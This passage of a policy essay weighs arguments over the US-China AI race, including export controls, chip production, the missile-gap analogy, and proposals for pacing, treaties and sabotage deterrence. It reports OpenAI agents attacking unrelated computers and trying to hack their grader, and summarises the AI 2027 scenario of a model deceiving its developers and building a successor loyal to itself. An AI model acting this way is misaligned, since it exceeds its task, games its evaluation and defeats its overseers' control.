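Military suppliers also benefit. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The department's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, so officials also had something to gain.

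Supporters of controls have interests too. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls hold back, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that bets on chips, energy and data centres. Critics of the race story also have some ties to others in the debate. A co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's wrote the Transformer article, and the publication's main funder has also paid for research at think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's controls.

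None of this makes a claim false. Amodei may want export controls because he fears what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI, and Jensen Huang may be right that the controls help Huawei. But a statement deserves more trust when it goes against the speaker's interests. Tencent's warning to investors that its models would be late is better evidence of a chip shortage than an American company's request for subsidies is evidence that China is racing.

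### The missile gap

The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is a useful test case because historians now know both what Washington believed and what the Soviet Union had. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to forecast its missile force.

| Date of American estimate | Period covered | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
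|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| Early 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | 1961 | 4 |

The analysts had little direct evidence at first. They knew roughly what Soviet factories could build and assumed they would build it. Khrushchev's boasts encouraged that assumption. The US Air Force, which would operate many of the new American missiles, usually gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960. Satellite photographs, available from August of that year, eventually showed that the United States was ahead.

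Washington kept building missiles after 1961 despite having better information. By then the armed forces had made plans, companies had contracts, and politicians had promised the missiles to voters. If the United States builds its AI policy around a Chinese race to superintelligence, evidence against that race may also come too late to change much.

The comparison with Soviet missiles in 1958 fails in several ways. Satellites can count missiles, but they cannot reveal a government's intentions or a model that a laboratory is keeping secret. But anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, so Washington knows more about Chinese AI than it knew about Soviet missiles. Estimates based on factory capacity can also be too low, as several forecasts of Huawei's production seem to have been. Khrushchev himself exaggerated Soviet strength, whereas in China companies make the boldest claims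 about AGI and the government is more restrained.

The missile gap is also a poor argument for complacency. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The analysts of the late 1950s were right about what the Soviet Union could build but badly wrong about when. Historians still disagree about how much the American build-up spurred the Soviet one.

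## The argument for acceleration

The case for building AI faster does not require that Beijing is already racing to superintelligence. It is enough that China could take the lead if the United States slowed down. The argument has four premises:

1. The first state with much stronger AI than its rivals gains a large and lasting advantage.
2. China is close enough behind that an American slowdown could cost the United States its lead.
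3. An American lead is better for the world, or at least for the United States and its allies.
4. Going faster adds more to the chance of leading than to the chance of a disaster.

Someone who accepts only the first three has a reason to hold China back or to protect American laboratories from theft, but not to go faster.

### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an early and unusually complete version of the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.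 Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even overcome an enemy's nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

Aschenbrenner wanted the lead partly for safety. With a lead of about two years, he argued, the United States could use some of that time to make sure it could trust its systems, for example by delaying for six months. He thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting safety rules.

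The Trump administration makes a broader version of the argument and says less about superintelligence as a weapon. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page claims that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. In the plan's preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

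The administration had to defend this policy in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown and several rival chief executives agreed. Trump refused, saying that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, and suggested that winning would help with the risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he phoned Jensen Huang the next day while Huang was speaking at a conference, and told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax". David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting rules that would protect established companies from new rivals, and said a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission.

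Trump repeated his refusal at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he conceded that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but said the United States would not allow any global regulation that restrained "SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence. He also said Americans had just invented it, though he may not have meant the word in its usual sense.

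Trump supports the fourth premise mainly by treating the chance of disaster as very small. The leaders of the laboratories disagree about the premise. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of the argument for racing, notes that in 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". His call for a slowdown two years later suggests he still worries about who leads but no longer thinks going faster is worth the risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

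### Selling chips to China or denying them

Accelerationists who agree that the United States must stay ahead disagree about whether to sell chips to China.

Supporters of selling chips to China hope to make it dependent on American supply, which Washington could later threaten to cut off. Huang argues that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips give Huawei less business. The administration leaned towards selling early in Trump's second term, when it promoted chip exports "far and wide", in the words of Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands*. A year later, its officials were warning that Chinese laboratories were catching up by taking American intellectual property, and were considering a ban on Chinese models.

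Those who want to deny China the chips see compute itself as the advantage. Feith wants the United States to innovate quickly at home, export to allies, and keep chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools from China. He thinks Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong measure of success, because Nvidia's sales there could lead to lost sales for the rest of the American industry. Chinese companies could use American chips to train better models and build stronger cloud services, then sell both in other countries in competition with American companies.

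Selling chips to create dependence works only if the customer accepts the dependence. Beijing understood the purpose and in effect blocked the H200, so the policy failed even after Washington had issued licences. Sales also give Washington little control, because it can stop future deliveries but cannot take back chips already in Chinese data centres. Renting compute would suit the strategy better, since an American provider can end the service at any time, but the new limits on rentals restrict the kind of access that gave Washington the most control.

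Denying China chips serves the goal of a larger American lead more directly than selling them does. The chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China by May 2026 could have provided about as much compute as Huawei's whole output for the year. Supporters of sales can still argue that a stronger Huawei in the 2030s would be worse than a better-supplied Alibaba in 2027. That argument is reasonable for someone who expects a long commercial contest, but it makes little sense for someone who expects superintelligence to decide the race within a few years.

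### Does the advantage come from invention or wide use?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks political leaders care too much about who makes a breakthrough. In an interview with The Wire China, he distinguishes invention from innovation, the first practical use of an invention, and from diffusion, its spread among users. Technologies like electricity change many industries, and he expects the country that spreads such a technology most effectively to gain the most from it.

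Ding's evidence comes from earlier industrial revolutions. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he argues that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because iron machinery gradually spread through its whole economy. He considers this more important than the famous boom in cotton textiles. Japan is his counterexample from the computer age. It was good at innovation, and many people expected it to overtake the United States in the 1990s. But the United States had more software engineers and computer scientists and used computers in more workplaces, according to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book.

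If AI develops in this way, having the best model a few months early is worth little by itself. Ding expects a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades, he told the South China Morning Post in an interview excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026). Each country can claim to be ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a November 2025 Microsoft estimate that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent in China. China still had more users, about 150 million to America's 58 million, because its population is larger. The percentages are probably more relevant to productivity, though neither figure measures how much work people do with AI. Every user needs compute, so China's chip shortage would hurt it in this contest too.

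Ding's history does not rule out a sudden military advantage. Ding (2023) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that his research was mainly about long-run economic growth and had less bearing on other ways states gain influence from technology. Aschenbrenner describes a process that takes months or years, which leaves a slower rival no time to adopt anything.

The evidence for such an advantage is thin, however. The Gulf War is partly an example of diffusion, because the coalition had already built its advanced weapons in large numbers and trained soldiers to use them. A country with a new weapon design would still need factories to produce it. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that hacking needs no factories and might disable an opponent's forces at once. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple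 Risk of an AI Race*, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. The United States was also the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union.

The first premise is therefore plausible if it means that the country that uses AI best will become richer and stronger. The claim that a lead of a few months would settle the contest depends on AI improving too fast for anyone else to respond.

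### Is China close enough?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by building more than the United States and stealing whatever else it needed. He thought SMIC's 7 nm process was good enough, since Nvidia's chips gave only two to three times more performance per dollar than the Ascend 910B, which was made with that process. He expected electricity to be the main limit on the largest clusters, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He called the number of chips China could make a "critical open question", but saw a reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years.

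He was right that chips of this class can train a fairly large model, as China Telecom's training run suggests. But chips, not electricity, are still the main limit on Chinese AI at the end of 2026. He noted in a footnote that China still used foreign high-bandwidth memory. Washington restricted exports of that memory to China six months later, and the supply of memory has since become the tightest limit on Huawei's production.

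Even on the highest estimate, Huawei's output in 2026 provides less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia's, yet the best Chinese models are only about six to eight months behind the best American ones. A six-month American delay, the length Aschenbrenner gave as an example, would eliminate most or all of that lead if China kept going at the same speed.

If the United States paused AI training, China would probably slow down too, because Chinese developers benefit from following American ones. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. American companies could also keep building data centres during a pause in training. The United States could come out of a six-month pause with a smaller lead in models and a larger lead in compute, then use that compute to pull ahead again. The loss would be permanent only if AI were improving so fast that China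 could turn a brief lead into a lasting one.

Stealing American methods could make the gap in chips less important. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) explains that Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the United States had 10 times as much computing and methods that were 10 times as efficient, it would be ahead by a factor of 100. If China stole the methods, that lead would fall to a factor of 10. Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years, American methods would be worth as much as having a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But Chinese models are only a short time behind, which suggests that their developers already have equivalents of many of these methods, so stealing them would now help less than he expected.

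Stealing a finished model's weights would help much more. At 8 bits per weight, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, the size of Alibaba's flagship, takes up 2.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. China would avoid the whole cost of training and could run the model on its own chips, which are better suited to inference than to training. Theft would close the gap in models at once, but China would still need enough chips to run many copies. If the stolen model could do AI research and the United States had eight times as much compute as China, the United States could run about eight times as many copies and get more research done.

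The risk of theft makes China more of a threat, but it is a poor reason to go faster, because a laboratory that speeds up without improving its security will have a better model for China to steal.

### Better for whom?

Aschenbrenner mainly fears that a dictator could use superintelligence to make his rule permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or start a coup. A robotic police force would do neither, and AI could search every citizen's messages for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner argues that nobody knows what the right values are, so he prefers democracies for their ability to correct mistakes rather than for having better values. This argument has some force even if China has no plans to dominate other countries.

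Many people in China have quite different expectations of American leadership. In September 2026, Chinese experts said that Americans who wanted to slow AI down and those who wanted to press on both aimed to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays this account from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, so it is better evidence of the official line than of independent opinion.

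American statements make that line easy to defend. The action plan calls for unchallenged dominance. In 2024 Amodei wrote of an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and China's Communist Party has studied the collapse as a warning. A Chinese official could also swap the two countries' names in the four premises and conclude that China must go faster. The third premise therefore persuades mainly people who already trust the United States, and stating it publicly may bring about the race it is meant to win.

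The argument also assumes that the United States would stay democratic. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI strong enough to defeat other countries' armed forces would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over the rest of the United States. That could be one company, one project leader or a small part of the security services. A rushed, secret project would leave little time to prevent this. The premise is easiest to defend for the United States and its allies, and only while their governments still answer to courts and voters.

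### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant accelerationists two assumptions: that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. They then argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating.

If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would soon leave their country defenceless, they would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. They might use cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and hope that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman reject all three possibilities. If China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have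 no need to race. Such a large project would be hard to hide, and a close race would leave no time for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem, because if China can steal the results, the United States gains no lead, and if China cannot, it has more reason to attack.

The assumptions also make losing control more dangerous and more likely. An AI that could defeat a nuclear power could also defeat its own makers. To give a decisive advantage, it would have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, which would leave its developers little time to test it.

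Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Their illustrative scores are 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table has these last two the wrong way round for the game they describe.) If p is the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back is better when

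10p > 2p + (1 − p)

or when p is more than one ninth. A government would thus need only about 11 percent confidence in its rival, so inspections could be far from perfect. The low figure follows from the invented scores, which make joint restraint five times as good as winning alone.

#### Replies to the trap

A preventive war may be much less likely than Katzke and Futerman think. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which also opposes racing, argues that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not destroy the programme, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over research that looks harmless. But it warns that the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Even then, sabotage seems more likely than a missile strike.

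An accelerationist can also argue that the United States needs to race even if China does not yet recognize the importance of AGI. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to recognize it eventually, so the United States might want to finish before then. American officials weaken this plan by repeatedly declaring a race in public, which could alert Beijing sooner.

The strongest reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that any treaty would be unstable while AI was close to superintelligence, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. He contrasts this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left both sides with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more.

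Katzke and Futerman answer that a cheater would also risk losing control of its AI. But one of their own examples shows that this risk may not deter a government. In the example, a government sees a 10 percent risk of disaster if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. If the government considers a Chinese success as bad as a disaster, it will go ahead unless an agreement reduces the chance of Chinese cheating to less than 10 percent. Inspectors might achieve this if superintelligence required enormous data centres. Katzke and Futerman concede that controlling development would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

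The trap also applies only to people who believe AI will give a decisive military advantage. Someone who just wants the United States to have the larger AI industry, as the administration did in 2025, can drop that assumption, and China would then have no reason to bomb data centres. But coming second would also be much less harmful, so the United States would lose less by slowing down. Accelerationists often combine the high stakes of Aschenbrenner's version with the low risks of the commercial one, and they need to explain why both would be true.

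### What Chinese hardware would have to show

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the fourth premise depends on how close China is. Suppose an American lead without a disaster scores 1, a disaster scores 0, and going fast raises the risk of disaster from 10 to 15 percent. The expected score is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the average score of the two possible leaders.

| Case | Chance that the US leads, slow and fast | Value of a Chinese lead | Score if slow | Score if fast |
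|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is close, and its lead would be as bad as a disaster | 80% and 90% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| China is close, and its lead would be half as good as an American one | 80% and 90% | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| China is far behind, and its lead would be as bad as a disaster | 95% and 97% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

In the second case, speed raises the chance of leading by ten percentage points and the risk of disaster by only five, but it brings no net benefit. In the third, going slowly is better even for someone who considers a Chinese lead as bad as a disaster. To justify speed, an accelerationist has to show that a slowdown would give China a substantial chance of leading.

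China could not get that chance by matching American chip production within a year or two. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's. If Huawei doubled its output every year and Nvidia's output stayed flat, Huawei would need almost five years to catch up. A large increase in memory production would help, but slowly. If CXMT raised its yield from 20 to 70 percent and its wafer starts from 30,000 to 100,000 a month, it would make nearly 12 times as many working stacks. SemiAnalysis does not expect that many wafers until 2028, and nobody has shown that CXMT can reach that yield.

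A national project is a more plausible way for China to overtake. If Beijing had pooled half of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in the country at the end of 2025, the project would have had 1 million. That might have matched a leading American laboratory, since King's figures imply that all the American frontier laboratories together used about 5 million. But many of China's chips are H20s or older domestic models scattered across the country's data centres, and could not easily work on a single training run. Accelerationists would need evidence that Beijing is gathering its best chips in a few well-connected sites, or making enough new chips to fill such sites, and that it could keep them supplied without foreign memory and rented compute. Public evidence does not yet show this.

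Acceleration is also harder to justify for those who favour denying chips to China, because the more successful the export controls are, the less the United States risks by taking more time. Feith says Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia because the controls work. Accelerationists can reply that China might still catch up through stolen weights, distillation or smuggled chips, but better security and enforcement would deal with those dangers more directly than faster development would.

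## The argument for caution

People who want more careful AI development agree that developers need extra time to make powerful systems safe, but they differ on how to get it. The United States could use up part of its lead, agree on limits with China, rely on the threat of sabotage, or slow down by itself. Each proposal depends on a different fact about Chinese hardware.

| Proposal | Where the extra time comes from | What has to be true of Chinese hardware |
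|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead and spend it | The gap between American and Chinese AI | China cannot soon replace the chips that export controls deny it |
| Mutual restraint | Both countries slow down together | Inspectors can find nearly all of China's AI chips |
| Deterrence | Each country fears sabotage if it rushes ahead | A Chinese project needs large clusters that are easy to find and slow to replace |
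| One-sided restraint | The United States slows down whatever China does | China is too far behind to take over during the delay |

### Keeping the lead and spending it

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has long argued for denying China chips. In "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", from January 2025, he predicted that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and that both countries would have such AI if China could get that many. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have it alone, at least for a time. His main worry then was military power. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he warned that even with equal AI, China could put more talent and money into military uses. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that fearing a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", because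 his worry was about two evenly matched countries.

By September 2026 safety had become Amodei's main concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

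Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would let training continue, but slowly enough to test and fix each model. To stop China from overtaking the United States in the meantime, he wants to restrict its access to chips and chipmaking tools and better protect American models from theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

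A lead gives the United States a limited amount of extra time. If it is seven months ahead and slows to half its normal speed, while China advances at the normal American speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month. China catches up after 14 months, when the United States has made seven months' less progress than it otherwise would have. A milder slowdown could last longer, but it would still provide only seven months of extra time. The lead would provide more if China advanced more slowly than the normal American speed.

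| China's speed, compared with normal American speed | Months until China draws level | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 7 months |
| 75% | 28 | 14 months |
| 50% or less | never | no fixed limit |

The current lead of six to eight months is therefore too short to provide Amodei's extra year or two unless something also slows China down. Chip controls do this somewhat, but preventing distillation might help as much. Chinese developers would also have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

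Anthropic expects the gap in chips to grow. According to The Decoder, the company's policy paper cites a forecast that Huawei's total compute will equal 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China may still have enough chips to build something dangerous. It had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is arguably the "millions" that Amodei warned about, though they are scattered across the country.

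#### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, shows what using up a lead could involve. A fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs in late 2027 that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. A Chinese rival that has stolen an earlier OpenBrain model is about two months behind. In the scenario, China has roughly 12 percent of the world's AI compute, close to the real figure of about 13 percent at the end of 2025.

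In the "race" ending, a committee of executives and officials keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, catches it deceiving its developers and shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to an older model and trains safer successors whose reasoning people can read. To preserve the United States' lead, the government gives OpenBrain most of its American competitors' compute, which raises the company's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent.

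Both endings begin with the same chips and the same lead, so the outcome depends on whether the committee is willing to use that lead to slow down. The story is not evidence that a two-month lead would be enough. Even the slowdown ending leaves a handful of people in control of superintelligence, and the forecasters do not recommend it as a plan.

#### Would anyone spend the lead?

The leader in a race often chooses to keep its lead rather than slow down, as the United States did with missiles after 1961. An American AI company that slows down may also lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up. Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public.

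In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its principles, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. In a reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says the record is more mixed and criticises Anthropic for encouraging others to race towards superintelligence.

Amodei's better answer is that Congress should make companies use the American lead over China to develop AI more carefully. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing, audits, and independent evaluators working inside each company. It would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and pace development at the frontier. All American developers would have to slow down together, so none would fall behind another by being careful. The plan's weakness is political, since Trump has refused to slow AI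 down.

Export controls could also make China hurry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that they raise the risk of conflict and damage the prospects for a global safety framework. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Urgency alone would not increase China's chip output, but it could lead China to test its models less, which no chip control can prevent. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, hostility between rivals can cancel the benefit of a larger lead.

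### Restraint by agreement

If both countries slowed down, neither would have to lose ground to the other. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their support matters because a slowdown could cost their companies money, but the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down.

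The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. Amodei's September essay describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compares to SALT, the talks in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cap their missile forces.

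*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in the New Indian Express objects that nobody outside a data centre can tell whether it is training a successor model or answering questions about recipes, whereas satellites can count missiles. It cites the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where they were harder to detect. An AI treaty would likewise have to limit something that inspectors can check.

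Chips are the obvious thing for an agreement to control. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. China Telecom's training run, at about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, would have exceeded the limit, so both countries would have to stop some of what they already do.

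AI Impacts asks what stops company heads who say AI is dangerous from agreeing on a pause with one another and with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Each side needs to know that the other has stopped. Reaching Xi is not the main difficulty, since Trump met him three times between May and November 2026.

#### Counting, locating and inspecting chips

Only a few factories make advanced logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could start by comparing the number of wafers that go in with the number of chips that come out. They could then record a serial number for every finished chip.

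Next, owners would declare where their chips are. Inspectors would check a random sample in person and use signals to confirm the location of others. They could look for undeclared clusters by their power lines and cooling equipment, or learn about them from employees.

Finally, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the owner would hand over a record of its training runs. By repeating short pieces of a run, inspectors could check that the record was genuine and matched the fingerprints. They would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of the declared chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

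1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Nvidia and Huawei would have to build this function into their chips or add it through an update, and owners would need assurance that inspectors could not steal their models. A limit on compute would also have to fall over time, because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

#### Why Chinese production makes this harder

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. Records at Nvidia, TSMC and Samsung could help them trace foreign chips and the many Huawei chips that contain foreign dies or memory, but not chips made entirely by SMIC and CXMT. Chips from Chinese designers provided about 45 percent of the compute in China at the end of 2025. Adding the 2026 estimates for domestic output and smuggling brings that share to about 56 percent.

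Without foreign memory, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. If Beijing hid a tenth of them, it would have 50,000, more than twice as many as the frontier training run described earlier needs. If production doubled, a tenth would be 100,000. Inspectors could not determine the number of chips from wafer counts alone, because CXMT gets 50 percent more memory stacks from the same wafers at a 30 percent yield than at 20 percent. They would therefore need access to the packaging plants where companies finish the chips.

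Beijing would have good reason to refuse, because American officials could use information about yields and machines to write stricter export controls. It would also want to inspect American data centres, where even more computing power could go uncounted. American cloud providers own 16 million H100-equivalents, so a 1% error could miss 160,000 of them.

Chinese chips use more power for the same computing, which makes a hidden cluster slightly easier for inspectors to detect. A cluster of Huawei 950PR cards equivalent to 20,000 H100s would draw about 30 megawatts for the chips alone, compared with 14 megawatts for actual H100s. But a large aluminium smelter uses several hundred megawatts, so a hidden cluster could still look like an ordinary industrial site. If Chinese output keeps growing, an agreement will be easier to verify in 2027 than in 2030.

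### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They expect states to sabotage a rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

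A rival would begin with spying and could then secretly damage a training run, for example by having an employee tamper with the code. If that failed, it could openly attack power stations or data centres, first with hacking and eventually with missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe states can already do this and that the threat should therefore discourage a sudden bid for superintelligence. To reduce the risk of war, they recommend building data centres far from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance.

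This kind of deterrence works best against a project that needs a few large clusters and cannot quickly replace them. China is more vulnerable than the United States in this respect. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia are half of Huawei's expected 2026 production of that chip. At its expected 2026 rate, Nvidia would produce the same amount of compute in less than two days. Replacing buildings and power equipment would take either country much longer.

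Detection is a serious problem because the threat of sabotage is aimed at progress inside a rival's laboratory, which is harder to see than the attack that nuclear deterrence threatens to punish. Spies would have to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeded, and an improvement in methods might leave no trace in satellite pictures. Developers can also keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere, so destroying a data centre may not destroy the model. States that fear sabotage will hide and protect their clusters, which would make treaty inspections harder.

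The threat could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. If a swarm like OpenAI's damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might assume that Washington had begun a sabotage campaign and respond in kind. Since quiet sabotage is a more believable threat than a missile strike, deterrence might delay a reckless project but is unlikely to stop a determined one.

### Restraint by one side

An AI that escapes its developers' control may harm them before anyone else. A country would gain little from being the first to build one, so its government might slow down even if its rival has not promised to do the same. Wang, who now works for Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

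mtslive, in *America First*, raises the possibility that the United States could pace AI alone, because no other country can produce a frontier model. The case for coordinating with China assumes that China would otherwise overtake. If it cannot, American developers can take more care without waiting for years of diplomacy.

Chinese hardware determines how long such a delay could safely last. A delay of a few months for testing looks tolerable, because China probably lacks the chips to build a large lead in that time. An indefinite halt would be much riskier, because each year would give Huawei and CXMT more time to fix their factories.

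A milder proposal is to delay only the release of new models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares this to medicine, where companies develop new drugs freely but have to test them before selling them. The United States would lose little of its lead in research, but the delay would not prevent accidents inside a laboratory, such as the damage OpenAI's agents did before any release decision.

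The main objection is that an unsafe Chinese system could harm Americans too. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing. Amodei rejects a general pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and because he thinks developers can make it safe. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. He therefore accepts the principle behind one-sided restraint but disagrees with its supporters about how dangerous AI is.

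Stopping alone might also persuade others. Chinese commentators dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China, which was easy while American companies were still moving at full speed. It would be harder to say the same of a pause that set American companies back and required nothing of China. Such a pause would be better evidence than an essay that the Americans' fear is sincere, though it might not be enough to make Beijing stop.

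### Do export controls and cooperation conflict?

Amodei wants the United States to restrict China's chips while working with it on safety. The New Indian Express complains that his September essay has three paragraphs on chips but only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The newspaper argues that in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci says it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though he concedes that the study did not test political leaders.

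Controls can also make an agreement easier to reach. If China has fewer chips, it can gain less by secretly breaking the rules, so Washington takes a smaller risk by signing. Controls get in the way most when an agreement requires inspections, because Beijing would have to open the same factories that Washington is trying to hold back. Talks that require no access to factories should suffer less. The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 have so far supported this view.

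#### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI by 24 September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes these as the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had met about AI in Geneva in 2024. Xi urged safeguards during his visit to Washington that week, while Trump resisted curbs, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026).

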